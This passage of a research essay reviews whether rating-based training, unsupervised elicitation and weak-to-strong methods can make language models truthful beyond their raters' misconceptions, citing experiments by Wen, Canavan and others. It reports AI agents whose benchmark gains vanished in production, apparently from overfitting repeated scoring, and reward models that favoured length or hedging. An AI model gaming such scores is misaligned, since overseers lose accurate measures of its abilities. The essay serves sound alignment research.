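The larger reward model did about as well as a single rater. Since most comparisons in its training data had only one rating, the model could in principle have done better by averaging out random errors, up to the level of several raters combined. It may have fallen short of that level, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance.

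The reward model matched raters on average but not on every kind of comparison. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the improvement made a summary longer, the larger model chose it 89% of the time, like the human judges. When the improvement made it shorter, people chose it about 76% of the time, but the model did so less than two-thirds of the time. Longer summaries were usually better, and the model apparently relied on that pattern too much. A reward model could make the same mistake with familiar-sounding answers, which are also usually better. It could then do worse than its raters on questions where the familiar answer is false.

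The policy trained against this reward model wrote summaries that raters preferred to those written by the Reddit posters themselves. Adjusted for length, the preference rate for the larger model's summaries was about 65%. Training on ratings can therefore produce a model that writes better summaries than the people it first learned to imitate. But a rater can check a summary against the post, and the experiment did not test whether raters would accept a surprising fact.

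### Labels from the model itself

If a pretrained model already knows more than its raters, developers could try to draw out that knowledge without asking raters at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together:

label score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

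Here α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part is a sum of log probabilities. If the model is given "people use nearly all of their brain" labeled true and a myth about lightning labeled false, it can easily predict "false" for the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If the labels were a random mixture, it would have no pattern to continue. The second part rules out contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both being true. Without it, the method can give every example the same label, which is useless but makes the labels perfectly predictable.

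Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method builds one gradually. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples, then picks another example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels. It repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start, but it does this less often as the search continues. It can also correct earlier labels. The researchers then train the model on the finished set.

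The table shows the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 models after training on different sets of labels. One set came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

| Task | Reference labels | Human raters' labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer correct? | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| School mathematics: is this solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
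| Alpaca: which answer is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

#### TruthfulQA

The first row is the most relevant to counterintuitive answers because its test is built from misconceptions. The method scored within about a point of training on the reference labels, while asking the untrained model gave only about 60%. A method that had learned to label popular beliefs as true should have scored very badly, so for this model and these questions, truth seems to have been an easier pattern to find than popularity. A smaller Llama did moderately worse with its own labels than with reference labels, so the result depends on how much the model has learned.

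Style may account for part of the score. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier reached 69% on a different version of the test using surface features alone, and a method that looks for any predictable pattern could exploit the same clues. The benchmark may also have been in the model's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues argue that the model's poor performance before training makes this less of a concern, but this is weak reassurance because their own method shows that a model can have learned much more than its answers to direct questions suggest.

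Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can identify most of the true answers in TruthfulQA without human raters. It does not show how the model compares with raters, because no raters judged the answers.

#### Guessing an author's gender

They did make that comparison on another task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people got 60% right on a sample of the test, while the model trained on its own labels scored about 80%. People also labeled 48 examples for use in a prompt, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct, so it is unsurprising that the prompt failed to bring out the model's ability.

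The model clearly judged better than people, but the poor human labels failed to reveal this ability. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, which uses thousands of ratings instead of 48. With more labels, random errors might have averaged out, but errors from shared stereotypes about how men and women write would not have.

#### Helpful and harmless answers

On Alpaca, a collection of requests with pairs of AI answers, the model's own labels produced better results than human ones. But the training data had one human label per pair, while the final test used the majority of four human labels. The method therefore predicted the majority view better than a model trained on individual raters' labels did. This is an advantage over noisy labels rather than over human judgment, since an error shared by most people would also appear in the test labels.

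If Alpaca had included the brain question and its raters had preferred the myth by 61 to 39, as in the example with British teachers, a majority of four raters would have chosen the myth about 75% of the time, excluding ties. The test would then usually have marked a model wrong for choosing the truth.

#### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The pretrained model labeled 5,000 pairs of answers by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train the assistant. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way using Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics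 and code.

The result is impressive, but the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, not from an answer key. If that model rewards plausible errors, an assistant could score well without being truthful. A direct test of the reward models was also less favorable. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 examples, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. So human labels, at least when they were good, still contributed something the model could not supply itself.

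Raters are also needed to tell a model what people want. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and their method did no better than chance at finding it, because nothing in the model's representation of a good poem would favor mentioning the sun. Factual questions, such as those about the brain, are different because their answers do not depend on anyone's taste.

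### When another pattern stands out more than truth

The labels that fit together best may not be the true ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which a feature other than truth might be more prominent in how the model represents the text. They tested several ways of drawing out a model's knowledge without labels, including a method related to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute, and probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. They did not test Wen and colleagues' own method or any method that retrains the model.

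In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them. The character's choice was random, but most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually reduced it by less than 2.

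Another test used statements from PolitiFact, each with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. With a prompt about whether the statements were correct, all methods except certain combinations of probes sorted them by political leaning instead. Combining several predictors or adding some training on easier questions sometimes helped, but no method performed reliably across the tests.

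#### Popular belief as a rival to truth

Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient than truth, though none of their datasets tested popular misconceptions. The possibility is worth taking seriously because a model that has learned to predict human writing has to represent its myths as well as its facts.

Labels based on popular belief could also pass both parts of Wen and colleagues' score, even when the belief is wrong. The labels would not contradict each other, because two different answers can't both be the most popular one. And a model given the brain myth and the knuckle-cracking myth, both labeled true, could easily predict which other claims should get that label.

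The TruthfulQA result suggests that this did not happen with a large Llama model. But that test consists largely of well-known myths whose corrections are common online. A misconception that few people have corrected would be a harder case, because the model's training data would contain the false claim far more often than the true one. Another reason for caution is that, in the experiment where a character endorsed a solution, that one opinion was enough to mislead most methods. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested similarly often favored answers that endorsed a user's misconception.

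A developer might not notice such a failure. These methods are most useful when nobody has reference labels, and without them a coherent set of popular errors looks much like a coherent set of truths. The model's confidence might not reveal the failure either. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no correct answer, confidence was about as high on the value judgments as on the mathematics.

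### Training on easy questions

Another approach, easy-to-hard training, still uses human labels, but only for questions that raters can judge well. Developers hope the trained model will do equally well on harder questions.

Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. On language questions, models were generally more accurate when their training data included harder examples, but large models often did well after training on only easy ones.

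Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. It scored a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with the larger Llama model and 67% of the time with the smaller one. The same kind of probe still tracked political leaning when it was meant to measure whether statements were correct.

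A question with a counterintuitive answer should count as "easy" only if raters get it right. A misinformed rater finds the question about the brain very easy but gets it wrong. If developers selected questions by how confident raters were or how often they agreed, they would include the myths they were trying to leave out.

Even a perfect selection would leave only questions on which truth and popular belief agree, such as number comparisons that hardly anyone gets wrong, so a model could match the labels by following either one. A better training set might include well-known myths labeled by experts, since truth and popular belief conflict on those questions. The hope would be that a model that learns to reject 500 known myths also rejects ones its developers have never heard of.

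### Newer weak-to-strong results

Several recent methods try to avoid training a strong model on a weak supervisor's bad labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harm the strong model. They trained a classifier to recognize questions the strong model can answer, and used its own answers as the labels for those questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the weak supervisor's labels can be trusted and discards the rest. On world knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, models trained on the remaining labels did about as well as models trained on reference labels, and sometimes better.

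Both ideas could help with misconceptions. A model could answer the question about the brain correctly even though its raters get it wrong, or a filter could remove their labels on that question. The filter would have to detect wrong labels that most people would defend, which may look quite different from a small model's mistakes.

Anthropic set AI agents to work on the problem in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of its researchers first spent seven days refining methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then worked for another five days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. According to Anthropic's technical report, the agents made this progress on a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Burns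 and colleagues had recovered only about 10% on this kind of task.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains behind the 97% recovery vanished in production. The agents could submit their methods for scoring repeatedly, so they may have found techniques that suited these two models and this dataset especially well.

In all of these experiments, the weak teacher was a model. Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers could check how well a weak model stands in for a human supervisor by having third-grade children supervise a strong model. For counterintuitive answers, adults with known misconceptions would be even more informative. Researchers could record what the adults believe, train a model on their ratings, and see whether the model repeats their errors on questions they never rated.

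### Truthfulness of released models

Public models offer another kind of evidence, since developers have trained many of them on human ratings. In 2022 Evans, Lin and Hilton compared several models on their TruthfulQA test. InstructGPT and the web-searching WebGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human demonstrations and ratings, did much better than GPT-3. Gopher, a larger DeepMind model with no such training for truthfulness, improved on GPT-3 much less. This suggests that the extra training mattered more than size, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the demonstrations.

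The gain for InstructGPT was smaller than it first appeared. Ouyang and colleagues used an automatic scorer when they found that it did about twice as well as GPT-3. When Evans and colleagues had people judge a random sample of its answers, the results were lower. InstructGPT often hedged, for instance by saying that a question was hard to settle because it depended on several factors. The scorer was trained on examples in which cautious answers tended to be true, so it rated these answers too highly, even when the factors did not explain the difficulty.

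Models have since improved much faster than the trend at the time implied. Evans and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT with a billion times as many parameters as GPT-3 would score only 48% on the multiple-choice test, though they rightly expected it to do better. Namjoo and colleagues report that current models come close to the human baseline on the newer two-choice version.

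Training on ratings has probably not filled these models with popular myths, but it is much harder to say that raters recognized the truths the models now give. Before anyone rates its answers, a current model is trained on far more text than GPT-3 was, including many corrections of popular myths. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how much of this knowledge a model can have without any ratings. The raters may only have taught the model to answer as a careful expert would, which they could do by rating answers to ordinary questions, without ever judging a myth.

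Raters' instructions also affect the result. WebGPT's raters had to treat unsupported claims as the most serious fault, while the workers in Sharma and colleagues' study only had to say which answer was better. Some companies also mix AI judgments into their training data, as Anthropic did for the reward model behind Claude 2. When a released model gives the right answer about the brain, an outsider can't tell whether that answer came from non-experts' preferences, AI judgments, or pretraining alone.

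The questions and reference answers of TruthfulQA have been public since 2021, so the pretraining data of newer models may include them. Comparing the same model before and after training on ratings reduces this problem, because both versions share the same pretraining data, but the training may still make the model better at using answers from that data.
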